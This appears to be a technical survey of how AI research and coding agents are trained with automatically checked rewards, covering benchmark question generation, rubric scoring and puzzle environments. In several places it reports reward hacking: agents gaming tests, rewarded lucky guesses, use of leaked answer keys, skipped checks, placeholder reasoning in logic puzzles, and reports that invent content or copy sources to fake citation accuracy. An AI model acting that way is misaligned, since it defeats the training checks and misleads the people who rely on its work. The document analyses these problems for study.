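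None of the studies above isolates the effect of training. In its 2025 study, METR hypothesizes that RLVR may make models better at work that a program can score than at other work. Ma and colleagues compared the same models with and without access to the tests, so the differences they saw come from the access and the instructions. Earlier training may explain why the agents responded to the tests as they did, but the experiment can't show that, and Ma and colleagues leave the question open.

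Training on tests also need not harm the qualities of code that the tests don't check. If the tests don't check documentation, a documented fix and an undocumented one receive the same reward, so GRPO doesn't push the model toward either. Documentation would suffer if something else discouraged it, such as a limit on output length, because documentation would leave less room for the fix.

METR's comparison of models hints that code quality can vary separately from the ability to pass tests. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had 61 and 60 passing changes under review, but GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in quality. These models differ in many ways besides how much they trained on tests, so the comparison doesn't show what caused either difference.

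A direct experiment would train one copy of a model on tests alone, train another on tests plus checks for the maintainers' other objections, and leave a third as it was. Maintainers would then review changes from all three without knowing which copy wrote them. If the copy trained on tests alone wrote worse code than the unchanged copy, the training would have caused the decline. If its code passed more tests and was otherwise just as good, the training would have widened the gap without making the code worse.

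## Research questions that are hard to answer and easy to check

A research report can't be tested by running it, as code can, and checking it statement by statement is slow. To improve a model's research ability, developers therefore often train it on questions that take dozens of searches to answer but have answers only a few words long. A program or a judge model can compare the answer with a stored reference. A person or a model writes such a question by starting from the answer and working backwards.

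The best-known collection of these questions is BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in April 2025. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how people wrote the questions. A writer chose a person, place or thing, picked several properties that together should fit nothing else, and asked what had those properties. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series with one actor who was born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father had worked in law enforcement for over 30 years. A searcher has to work out which of many series to look up, but anyone who has the title can check these clues in a few minutes.

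For each question, the writers made sure that another person could not answer it within ten minutes. They also confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without web access, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent failed to answer it.

### How many clues make an answer unique

Suppose there are a million candidates, and each of three independent clues fits 1% of them. The expected number that fit all three is

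1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

Three clues usually aren't enough to make the answer unique. The intended answer is certain to fit because the writer took the clues from it, so the calculation gives the expected number of other candidates that also fit. That number is one, which means the chance that no other candidate fits is about e^(−1), or 37%. A fourth clue reduces the expected number to 0.01 and makes the answer unique 99% of the time.

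Writers also blur the clues so that a search engine can't match them directly. For example, "2011" becomes "the early 2010s". A blurred clue fits more candidates, so the question needs more clues:

| Clues | Rivals if each clue fits 1% | Chance of a unique answer | Rivals if each clue fits 4% | Chance of a unique answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 37% | 64 | almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% | 2.6 | 8% |
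| 5 | 0.0001 | over 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Real clues are rarely independent. For example, a singer born in Nashville is more likely than other singers to perform country music. If 20% rather than 1% of the candidates that fit the first clue also fit the second, three clues leave 20 other candidates.

If a question has a second valid answer that its writer didn't think of, the checker rejects that answer. Suppose a policy always finds one of the two answers, each half the time. Every attempt is correct, but half of them earn no reward, and GRPO discourages the searches that led to the second answer. The 50% pass rate also makes the question look ideally difficult. A filter that drops questions the policy always or never passes won't catch the problem, because a group of eight attempts would include both passes and failures more than 99% of the time.

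### Scores and leaks

When BrowseComp appeared, most systems answered under 10% of its questions correctly, and the best, which used a lot of computing power on each question, answered about half. Allabadi and colleagues tested three research systems, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, on a sample of 60 questions, and none answered any correctly. By mid-2026 the best scores were around 85%. *SearchArt* (Mei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 84.4% for GPT-5.5, 84.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 83.4% for the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These figures come from different developers' reports, so differences of a point or two mean little.

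An agent that searches the live web can also come across a page that quotes a question and its answer. *KARL* (Chang, Drozdov and colleagues, 2026), for instance, prints one of the questions in full, along with its system's answer and the clues that led to it. BrowseComp-Plus, a later version, avoids this by pairing 830 of the questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, which the agent searches instead of the web. But some of the answers may still be in a model's pre-training data.

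BrowseComp also covers only a narrow kind of research. Mei and colleagues point out that people's everyday requests are often open-ended and depend on their preferences. In one of their examples, someone asks whether to replace two 27-inch monitors with a single 32-inch one for programming, spreadsheets and occasional gaming. A good reply takes a lot of searching, but there is no short reference answer to compare it with.

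### Letting models write the questions

People wrote BrowseComp, but training needs far more questions than they can write cheaply, and it can't use the benchmark's own. Four systems illustrate how developers have automated the work:

| System | Starting material | Questions removed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor | A graph of facts gathered from the web | Those solved in all eight attempts | 0.9 for the right answer, 0.1 for correct format |
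| KARL | Documents that an agent finds in a fixed collection | Near-copies of example questions; those solved always or never; ambiguous ones | 1 or 0 for the answer |
| TRACE | One document and others related to it | Those that need only one document; those whose answer a second model can't derive | Exact match, a little for format, and credit for useful searches |
| SearchArt | A graph of facts, ranked by difficulty | Easy ones; those that a stronger agent never solves | The answer, correct format and a suitable number of turns |

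*WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) starts with a rare entity from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A program searches the web for information about the entity and records related entities and their connections in a graph. It then moves on to one of the new entities or returns at random to an earlier one, until the graph reaches a set size. A model writes a question about part of the graph and obscures the details. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601* also describes generating questions from graphs with obscured details.

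One WebSailor question describes the writer of a Christian hymn who died around the middle of the fifth century. It asks for a scientific chronology of past environmental conditions that ends in the year the writer died. The answer is a tree-ring chronology covering the years 300 to 450. Only a date connects the hymn with the tree rings, so a search engine is unlikely to find a page that mentions both. But any other environmental chronology ending in the same year would also fit.

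Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can guarantee the stored answer satisfies the clues, but not that it is the only one that does. DeepSeek-R1 with web access scored 38.9% on their questions, compared with 84.4% on an earlier training set. They attribute the low score partly to questions with more than one answer, which means that some of the apparent difficulty comes from rejecting correct answers.

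In KARL, from the software company Databricks, an agent searches a document collection for up to 60 steps and then proposes eight questions with answers. The model in training attempts each question eight times, and the developers drop the questions on which all the attempts agree. GPT-4o-mini then reads each remaining question, its reference answer and the attempts' final answers, and judges whether the failures were due to an ambiguous question or a wrong reference. This second filter may catch cases where an answer marked wrong also fits the question, which a filter based on pass rates can't do.

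*TRACE* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) has a model write a question that requires at least two documents, along with the answer and a chain of reasoning. A second model call receives only the question and the documents and has to work out the answer. If the two answers differ, *TRACE* discards the question. This catches answers that the documents don't support, but it can't find a different answer in a document that neither call received.

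### Keeping a hard question only if someone can solve it

If every attempt at a question fails, the question may be very hard or it may be broken. Mei and colleagues at Huawei use a stronger agent to tell the difference. First, a baseline model tries each question several times without any tools, and the team discards any question it answers correctly even once, because it could have answered from memory. The same model then tries the remaining questions with web search, and the team gives priority to those it solves at most half the time. Finally, a stronger agent tries these questions several times, and the team keeps only those for which it reaches the stored answer at least once.

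One such question starts with a British telegraph director who nearly drowned in a shipwreck in the Red Sea in the late 1860s. He hired a German engineer, who married an Armenian woman whose father was a general for a royal figure. That royal figure sent his country's first domestic telegram to his brother, and the question asks which city the brother was in. A strong model took 125 turns to find the answer, Shiraz, but checking it only requires comparing one word.

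One success shows that an agent can reach the stored answer, but not that the answer is unique. If two cities fitted the clues and the stronger agent found each half the time, four attempts would include the stored one 94% of the time. The earlier stages add to this concern because favoring questions that the baseline model often gets "wrong" also favors questions with several valid answers. The last stage removes few of these questions. It would help to check whether the failed attempts tend to agree on another answer.

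### What the training added

| System and starting model | Test | Before | After | Imitated other models first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor, Qwen2.5-72B | BrowseComp | 0.6 (no web access) | 12.0 | yes |
| SearchArt, Qwen3.5-27B | BrowseComp | 61.0 | 70.1 | yes |
| KARL, GLM 4.5 Air | BrowseComp-Plus | 44.7 | 59.6 | no |
| TRACE, Qwen3-4B | BrowseComp-Plus | 7.2 | 35.6 | no |
| TRACE, Qwen3-30B | BrowseComp-Plus | 8.4 | 42.6 | no |

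(The KARL row is for a version trained only on this kind of question.)

TRACE gives the clearest measure of what reinforcement learning can do alone. Tao and colleagues took reasoning models, gave them tools to search, open a page and find text in it, and applied GRPO without first training them on any successful searches. With a reward for the final answer and a little for format, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 7.2 to 30.0 and the 30-billion-parameter model's from 8.4 to 36.4. The rest of the gain in the table came from also giving credit for individual searches.

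KARL also gained its 14.9 points without copying a stronger agent, since the model in training writes the questions and makes the attempts it learns from. But its training questions come from the same document collection as the test. The developers set aside 230 BrowseComp-Plus questions for testing and used the other 600 as examples for the question writer. They describe removing new questions that resembled the 600 examples, but don't mention removing any that resembled the test questions. Tao and colleagues trained on a separate collection, so their gains are better evidence that the skill carries over to new documents.

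Before reinforcement learning, SearchArt's model learned to imitate successful searches by larger models, including Qwen3.5-397B, which scores 78.6 on BrowseComp. Mei and colleagues report scores only from before and after the whole process, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the starting score of 61.0 comes from the base model's developer and the final score from Mei and colleagues' own tests. On BrowseComp-Plus, where they measured both, the score rose from 58.4 to 63.5.

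WebSailor's imitation stage used just over 2,000 searches by other open models. Li and colleagues kept only searches that reached a right answer and took more than five tool calls, and had another model replace the long reasoning with a short justification for each step. When they skipped this stage for the 32-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning still improved it, but it ended up well behind the model that had gone through the stage, especially on BrowseComp. They attribute the gap to the fact that almost every early attempt received no reward.

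The same explanation may account for TRACE's success without imitation. If a model solves 7.2% of questions and all are equally hard, a group of eight attempts contains a success 45% of the time. At 0.5%, this falls to 4%. A few thousand demonstrations can therefore help a model that almost never succeeds, while a model that succeeds occasionally can learn from its own attempts.

### What reinforcement learning changed

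Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve new questions, or it might make the model more consistent on questions it could already sometimes solve. WebSailor's results suggest a considerable gain in consistency, because its accuracy with one attempt improved proportionally much more than its chance of being right at least once in three attempts.

Chang and colleagues also claim direct evidence that their model learned to solve new questions. Of the generated questions that the untrained model failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once in 16 attempts. But luck could explain much of this result. If the untrained model's real success rate on each of those questions were 3%, it would solve about 39% of them at least once in a second set of 16 attempts.

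The evidence about when to stop searching is stronger. On 87 test questions, the untrained model and two successive versions of KARL all found every document they needed. The average number of searches fell from 91 to 52 to 32, while the share of right answers rose from 53% to 64% to 71%. Since the untrained model had already found the documents, the improvement on these questions came from using them better and settling on an answer.

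Chang and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation. They trained one version of KARL by reinforcement learning on two tasks, BrowseComp-style questions and medical reports. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each task, and trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate both specialists. The two approaches scored almost the same on those tasks, 69.4 and 69.1. On four other search tests, KARL improved from 53.7 with one attempt to 62.7 when it combined ten, while combining attempts only raised the imitating model's score from 59.4 to 59.6. The paper's wording suggests that 59.4 is the imitating model's score with a single attempt, in which case it scored higher than KARL when each had only one attempt.

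The gains also depend on what the model searches. TRACE raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 28.4 points on BrowseComp-Plus, but only from 3.3 to 6.7 on the original BrowseComp, where it had to search the live web. On xbench-DeepSearch, a Chinese test that also uses the live web, the score rose from 19 to 49. Some of what the model learned therefore carried over to another language and search engine, though not enough for the hardest questions. These tests don't measure whether the gains also carry over to writing reports.

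### What the final answer does not show

A reward for the final answer is the same whether the policy searched carefully or guessed luckily. One of TRACE's generated questions asks how many of three women share a certain surname. With only four possible answers, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and a group of eight guesses contains at least one success 90% of the time. GRPO would then reinforce whatever searches came before the lucky guess.

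The policy's attempt at this question also shows how an unsupported step can go unnoticed. The policy searched an incomplete page for the surname "Bush", found no match, and concluded that none of the women had that name. The attempt failed because the right answer was two, but the same faulty inference would have earned the full reward if the answer had been zero.

The reward also doesn't depend on where the policy found the answer. A policy that answers "Shiraz" gets the same reward whether it read the name in a history of the Persian telegraph, an unreliable forum post or a leaked copy of the answers.

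Skipping a check can even be sensible under this reward. Chang and colleagues describe a question with five clues, on which the untrained model used up its 200 steps trying to confirm them all. KARL answered without confirming the last clue, once after 57 steps and once after only seven. If each clue fits 1% of a million candidates, an answer that fits four of them is already right about 99% of the time, so checking the fifth adds almost nothing to the expected reward. In a report, however, the fifth clue might be a statement that the client relies on. (The reward also gives no credit for admitting that the evidence is insufficient.)

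Mei and colleagues try to discourage careless attempts by tying a bonus or penalty to the number of turns. With a limit of 100 turns, an attempt gets the full bonus if it takes between 20 and 70, and a penalty if it takes fewer than 10 or more than 80. This discourages instant guesses and overly long searches, but it also penalizes a policy that finds good evidence in five turns, and it still gives the bonus to a guess made after 30.

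TRACE looks more closely at the individual steps. After each search or page, a frozen copy of the starting model computes the average log-probability of the tokens in the reference answer, given everything the policy has read so far. The remaining gap, d, is minus that average plus 0.1, and the credit for a step is:

credit = ln(d before the step ÷ d after the step)

Suppose d is 5.1 at the start. An irrelevant page reduces it to 5.0 and earns a credit of ln(5.1/5.0), or about 0.02. The next page names the right person, which reduces d to 0.2 and earns ln(5.0/0.2), or about 3.22. The credits add up to ln(5.1/0.2), about 3.24, however many steps the policy takes, so it can't earn more by adding pointless searches. A search often helps only when the policy opens one of the results, so the method also passes some of the credit for a step back to the steps just before it.

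A model can now earn credit for a useful search in a failed attempt and lose credit for a harmful step in a successful one. This added about the last six points to each model's BrowseComp-Plus score, though each result comes from a single training run. Too much weight on the step credits made the results worse.

But the credit measures only whether a page makes the reference answer more predictable. A leaked answer key would therefore receive a lot of credit, as would an unreliable page that happened to name the right person. Tao and colleagues also note that the method suits short answers and may not work for long or open-ended ones.

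A developer could instead require the policy to find particular documents, but that would reject some correct answers. Chang and colleagues found that KARL sometimes answered correctly without retrieving any of the documents that BrowseComp-Plus lists as evidence. They checked these attempts and saw that the model had found the answer in other relevant documents missing from the list.

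## From short answers to research reports

An agent that learns to find a hidden city or a forgotten television series gets practice at searching, reading and abandoning false leads. Helping someone decide whether to replace two monitors with one larger one takes those skills too, but the agent must also work out which differences matter for that person's desk and job, reconcile conflicting reviews and say where the evidence is weak. It should also cite sources for the facts the decision depends on and organize the report sensibly. A reward for a short final answer doesn't directly cover these additional requirements. Experiments suggest that search training improves reports somewhat, and that training on reports improves them further.

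### How far search training carries over

Many of these experiments use DeepResearch Bench, which has 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. A judge model scores the agent's report and a strong reference report for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability. Meituan's LongCat team (2026), in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, gives the formula for the overall score:

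100 × agent's score ÷ (agent's score + reference's score)

A result of 50 means the judge rated the two reports equally, and 40 means the agent's report received two thirds of the reference's score.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent that other developers built from Qwen3-30B-A3B and trained primarily on search questions with short answers. They ran both models in the same simple framework, then used reinforcement learning with rubrics to train them to write reports.

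| Model | DeepResearch Bench before report training | After report training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 35.0 | 41.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 40.5 | 45.2 |

Tongyi DeepResearch, the search-trained agent, started 5.5 points ahead and was still 4.2 points ahead after both models had trained on reports. Its lead was largest for instruction following and smallest for readability. But it had also learned from other examples of tool use, so training on short questions may not explain the whole lead.

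Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, trained the same base model on a mixture of search tasks and report tasks.

| Test | What it requires | Tongyi DeepResearch | QUEST-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | One hidden fact | 43.4 | 37.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Short answers to expert questions | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| GAIA | Short answers found with tools | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mind2Web 2 | Cited answers that meet many constraints | 16.7 | 28.6 |
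| DeepResearch Bench | A report | 40.5 | 45.3 |
| LiveResearchBench | A report | 56.3 | 74.1 |

Each agent did best on the kind of task that its training emphasized, although QUEST-30B also led on BrowseComp-Plus, 48.2 to 44.5. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because QUEST learned to search partly by imitating Tongyi DeepResearch, and it also imitated reports that GPT-5.2 had polished. QUEST's reward for reports uses the same four criteria and formula as DeepResearch Bench, so LiveResearchBench is the better evidence that its reports improved.

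Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *DR Tulu*, though of imitation rather than reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate GPT-5's searches and answers on a mixture of short questions and report requests. Scores on all the report benchmarks fell substantially when they left out the report requests. Leaving out the short questions hurt short answers but made little difference to reports.

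Transfer from reports to short answers was more encouraging. Reinforcement learning on reports alone raised the model's average on three short-answer tests from 58.0 to 61.3, mostly because of a 7-point gain on one of them. The model still did poorly on at least one kind of search, as Xie and colleagues measured a success rate of only 1.6% for DR Tulu on Mind2Web 2.

Shao and colleagues also make a more dramatic comparison, but it doesn't clearly show whether training on short questions makes reports worse. Over four report benchmarks, DR Tulu averaged 65.6, while two 7-billion-parameter agents trained on short questions averaged 14.9 and 10.3. Those two scored below untrained Qwen3-8B with search tools, which averaged 31.9. But WebExplorer-8B, which also trained on short questions, averaged 44.4, and Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 50.0. These agents differ in size and starting model, and none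 of the search-trained ones cite sources, which one of the benchmarks requires.

Model size seems to matter more for reports than for short answers. Xie and colleagues trained smaller models by imitation on the same data. A model with 2 billion parameters did well on Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA but fell far behind on both report benchmarks.

### QUEST's trees of criteria

Each training task in QUEST has a rubric tree, which breaks a request into smaller and smaller requirements until each is simple enough to check. Suppose the request is for three hiking trails that are under 10 km and allow dogs, with a source for each. The tree has a branch for each trail, and each branch has three leaves: length, dogs and source. Each leaf scores 0 or 1, and each branch combines the scores below it. If an agent's only mistake is that one trail doesn't allow dogs, simple averaging gives (1 + 1 + 2/3)/3,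 or about 0.89. Any three suitable trails can earn full marks, so the task doesn't need a unique answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 builds such a task by starting from trending search topics, browsing the web, and turning what it finds into a tree of constraints and then a question. GPT-5 writes a program that scores answers against the tree.

For reports, the main branches are always instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight, each with task-specific criteria. A judge model reads the policy's report alongside one by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scores both from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The formula from DeepResearch Bench then converts the weighted totals into a score from 0 to 1, which determines the reward.

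| Score from the formula | Policy's total as a share of the reference's | Reward, s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 100% or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 90% to 100% | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 82% to 90% | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 74% to 82% | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | Below 74% | 0 |

Two simpler schemes failed. When the judge graded each report on its own, as satisfying a criterion fully, partly or not at all, about half the scores were close to the maximum. When the judge compared each report with a stronger model's and declared a win, tie or loss, the policy nearly always lost. In both cases, many attempts got the same reward, which left GRPO with little training signal.

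A further check covers citations. Another model reads the cited pages and computes f, the share of citations that support their claims, leaving out those it can't decide. The final reward is:

R = 0.75s + 0.25fs

A report with s = 0.5 and 80% of its citations supported earns 0.375 + 0.1 = 0.475. Since f multiplies s, good citations add little to the reward when s is low. But f is the share of citations that are supported, so a report with one supported citation and many uncited claims gets the same f as a report with fifty supported citations.

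The training set has about 8,000 tasks, of which a little over a quarter are reports. Reinforcement learning used 1,133 of them, including 269 reports, and the rest were used for imitation. The larger QUEST-35B scored 30.7% on Mind2Web 2 and 48.2% on DeepResearch Bench, slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research, which scored 28.0% and 47.0%. On BrowseComp, QUEST-35B scored 64.6% with a strategy that discards the agent's accumulated search history, and 45.5% without that strategy.

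Imitation training lowered QUEST-35B's report scores below the untrained model's, and reinforcement learning then raised them substantially. This suggests that the better reports come more from the rubric reward than from GPT-5.2's polishing. However, reinforcement learning slightly lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA.

### DR Tulu's changing criteria

QUEST fixes its criteria before training, whereas DR Tulu keeps adding and removing them during training. At the start, a model searches the web for each question and writes some permanent criteria based on what it finds. At each training step, it reads all the policy's attempts, including their searches, and proposes new criteria. Some reward useful information found in an attempt. Others penalize bad behavior, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate.

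The judge gives each criterion a mark j of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the report's score is:

S = Σ wₖjₖ ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose two good qualities have weights of 2 and 1, and copying has a weight of −1. A report that fully shows the first quality, partly shows the second and copies a little scores (2 + 0.5 − 0.5)/3, or about 0.67.

After each group of attempts, the program drops any criterion on which they all scored the same and keeps those whose scores vary most. GRPO problems of medium difficulty are chosen for the same reason. This filtering also addresses the inflated scores in QUEST's first scheme. But it can keep a trivial criterion because the scores on it vary, and it may drop an important one because every attempt fails it.

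Imitation had brought the average over the four report benchmarks to 53.9, and reinforcement learning raised it to 65.6. The changing criteria explain only a small part of that gain, since using only the initial criteria lowered scores by at most about 2 points. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward during training did not always mean a higher benchmark score.

### Good reports without a reward for reports

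*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (Bai, Bing and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that seems to have learned to write reports from training on short answers. On 50 research requests, MiroThinker-H1 scored 76.8 for report quality, the highest of the systems compared and just above ChatGPT-5.4 Deep Research at 76.4. It scored lower than ChatGPT for factual accuracy, 79.1 against 85.5, and came second overall.

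The model's reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers and penalized bad formatting. An earlier stage trained it to prefer attempts with correct final answers over those with incorrect ones. Neither stage rewarded the quality of a report. However, the model started from a Qwen3 model that could already write at length, and before these two stages it was trained on examples of planning, reasoning and summarizing evidence, along with general instruction-following data.

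To show that training on short answers improved the reports, the comparison would need a score for that starting model, which it lacks. The three versions of the agent do allow a rough check:

| Version | BrowseComp | Report quality | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini | 67.9 | 75.4 | 78.4 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| MiroThinker-H1 | 88.2 | 76.8 | 79.1 |

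A 20-point difference in finding hidden facts corresponds to a difference of only 1.4 points in report quality. Most of H1's advantage comes from checking its work while it answers, not from extra training. The result therefore shows that an agent can write good reports without being rewarded for them, but it doesn't show that the agent learned to do so by searching. Lidong Bing, a core contributor to the paper, also co-wrote the framework that generated the requests and scored the reports.

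An earlier version of MiroThinker did much worse in another test. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had experts add detailed requirements to the DeepResearch Bench tasks. MiroThinker and Tongyi DeepResearch had the two lowest scores for report quality, 33.5 and 30.1, while Gemini's research agent scored 51.0. The two search-trained agents averaged about one and three effective citations per report, compared with 48 for Gemini.

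### How reports go wrong

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also used about 1,000 reports from various agents to build a list of 14 kinds of failure. Five language models proposed categories, and human experts refined them. The six most common account for about three quarters of all the failures:

| Failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Inventing content to seem rigorous | 19.0% |
| Gathering too little information | 16.3% |
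| Shallow analysis | 11.1% |
| Departing from the requested content or format | 10.7% |
| Misunderstanding the request | 10.6% |
| Failing to verify information | 8.7% |

Poor organization made up only 2.3% of failures, and failure to combine information from different sources made up 2.9%. Search training should help with the second row of the table, but it does little about the first row because the reward covers only the final answer.

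Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, examined the steps that agents took. On 100 BrowseComp questions, the most common error was poor search queries, which affected 47 attempts by MiroThinker-30B and 41 by GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini also stopped too early on 20. On 100 report tasks, two other agents made quite different mistakes:

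| Error | Open Deep Research with GPT-5 | Step Deep Research with Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting from the request | 51 | 7 |
| Making claims that the sources don't support | 25 | 80 |
| Ignoring contradictions or relying too much on one source | 10 | 23 |

The contrast between searching and report writing comes partly from the method, because the researchers used separate lists of errors for the two kinds of task. They would not have counted a report agent's poor queries. The two report agents also differ greatly, so their errors may come as much from the model and framework as from the task.

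*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how searching affects a report. It reversed the usual conversion by having experts turn 50 short-answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam into report requests. The experts removed anything that gave away the answer and kept general directions about what to analyze. A judge model marked the reports against fixed criteria, and a separate program checked their claims against sources. All scores are out of 10.

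| Model | Meeting the request | Sound analysis | Structure | Integrity of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 5.08 | 5.70 | 6.89 | 2.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 4.57 | 5.14 | 6.15 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5.2, no search | 5.54 | 6.21 | 7.20 | 2.11 |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 5.50 | 6.05 | 7.13 | 5.57 |

Search made the information in the reports much easier to trace and verify. In other respects, Claude's reports got worse and GPT-5.2's barely changed. Han and colleagues suggest that material from many sources can make the argument less clear. If so, agents that get better at finding material also need to get better at selecting what to include.

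### A rubric is also a proxy

Scoring a report by a list of criteria is itself a conversion, with its own coverage gap. Gupta and Joshi count misspecified criteria as a source of error separate from a judge's wrong verdicts. Suppose a rubric for the monitor question requires a price comparison, three cited reviews and a clear recommendation. A report could meet all three criteria without mentioning that the buyer's laptop can't run the larger monitor at full resolution. A judge that applied the rubric perfectly would still give the report full marks, because the rubric has no criterion for compatibility.

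Two sensible sets of criteria can rank the same reports differently. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' test, Tongyi DeepResearch scored lowest for report quality but met 67.5% of the experts' checklist items, compared with 63.0% for Gemini.

Lv and colleagues measured how well different rubrics match human preferences. Experts compared over 5,600 pairs of reports, with at least three judging each pair. Under a general rubric written by people, the preferred report got the higher score only 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. Rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for each question raised this to 60.8%, but GPT-5 did almost as well (60.3%) when it scored the reports without a rubric. The researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question, so a general rubric might still separate a good report from a much worse one.

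They then trained a model to write better rubrics, using the experts' choices to check them. A rubric earned +1 if it led a judge to score the preferred report higher and −1 otherwise, with smaller adjustments for its form and apparent quality. The trained model's rubrics matched the experts' choices 65.7% of the time. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the researchers treat as a practical ceiling. The true ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because the labels are majority votes, and an expert should match a majority more often than they match a single colleague.

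Finally, they used the different rubrics to train Tongyi DeepResearch, with the same workflow and the same judge model each time.

| Rubrics used in training | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|
| None (no report training) | 41.8 |
| General, written by people | 42.9 |
| Written by GPT-5 for each question | 43.4 |
| Written by the trained model for each question | 49.3 |

Changing only the rubrics raised the gain from 1.1 points to 7.5. In a similar experiment by Shao and colleagues, training with a single general rubric raised the score on one report benchmark by 7 points but lowered scores on the other three, so the average barely changed. Training with criteria based on a web search for each question raised the average by 2 points.

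Changing the judge seems to matter less. Shao and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini with the much weaker Qwen3-8B to write and apply the criteria. After 1,000 steps the average was 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the stronger pair. They replaced the writer and the judge together, so the experiment can't separate the two effects, but the combined effect was small.

Making criteria more detailed does not necessarily improve them either. Han and colleagues compared the scores of five judge models with those of human experts on 45 reports. The average correlation was 0.66 with broad criteria and 0.64 with those criteria split into 101 specific items. Adding an expert's notes on what each report should contain raised it to 0.73. The notes also made the choice of judge less important, since the standard deviation of the correlation across judges fell from 0.12 to 0.06.

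None of these experiments keeps the same poor rubric while training policies with increasingly capable judges, which would be the direct test. A capable judge might partly make up for a vague criterion such as "insightful" by applying its own standards, but it is less able to do so when the criterion is specific and wrong.

Expert notes are practical for 50 test questions but expensive for thousands of training tasks. Meituan's LongCat team instead takes questions and criteria from published review articles. A program searches other sources for each fact that a report must include, and the team revises or drops any criterion that those sources don't fully support. This keeps the policy from losing marks for omitting a fact that appears only in the hidden review article, but the selection of facts still comes from that article.

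## Puzzles generated by a program

A program can make up a puzzle and check its solution, so puzzles don't require documents that contain an answer, as research questions do, or sources that support grading criteria, as rubrics do. The program usually has a setting for difficulty, such as the size of a sudoku grid. Researchers call the generator and checker together an environment, and one environment can supply as many tasks as a training run can use. Few people want a language model to solve sudoku for them, so developers who train on puzzles are relying entirely on transfer to other tasks.

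### One puzzle from generation to score

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

A generator produces such statements from templates, but it can't assume that they make a fair puzzle. The solver program in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), where these puzzles come from, therefore tries every combination of knights and knaves. A combination works if every knight's statement is true and every knave's is false:

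| Zoey | Oliver | Zoey's statement | Oliver's statement | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | false | false | no |
| knight | knave | true | true | no |
| knave | knight | false | true | yes |
| knave | knave | true | false | no |

Exactly one combination works, so the program keeps the puzzle and stores the solution. If Oliver had said only that Zoey is a knave, the second and third rows would both work, and the program would discard the puzzle. If it kept the puzzle, a policy could give a valid solution and lose its reward because the program had stored the other one.

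Xie and colleagues give 1 point for an answer in the required format and subtract 1 for any other format. They add 2 points if every identity is right, subtract 1.5 if any is wrong, and subtract 2 if the answer is missing or unreadable. They had to tighten the format rules several times because early versions of the policy skipped the reasoning, guessed repeatedly, or wrote "thinking process here" in place of the reasoning.

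Adding people makes the puzzle harder and guessing less useful. A blind guess is right one time in 4 with two people and one time in 256 with eight.

Some checkers, such as one for sudoku, accept any valid solution and don't need a stored one. The generator can also start from the answer. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment that picks a function, differentiates it and gives the policy the derivative to integrate. The program never has to integrate, which is harder than differentiating.

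### Training on one kind of puzzle and testing on another

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released a library of over 100 environments in areas such as algebra, geometry, logic and games. To measure transfer within an area, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several tasks from that area and tested it on one they had left out. Accuracy rose by 11.7 percentage points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithmic tasks and 6.3 in arithmetic. In games it rose from 0 to 3.3%, or about five right answers over three runs of 50 problems.

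They then trained on one area and tested on others. These are some of the results:

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
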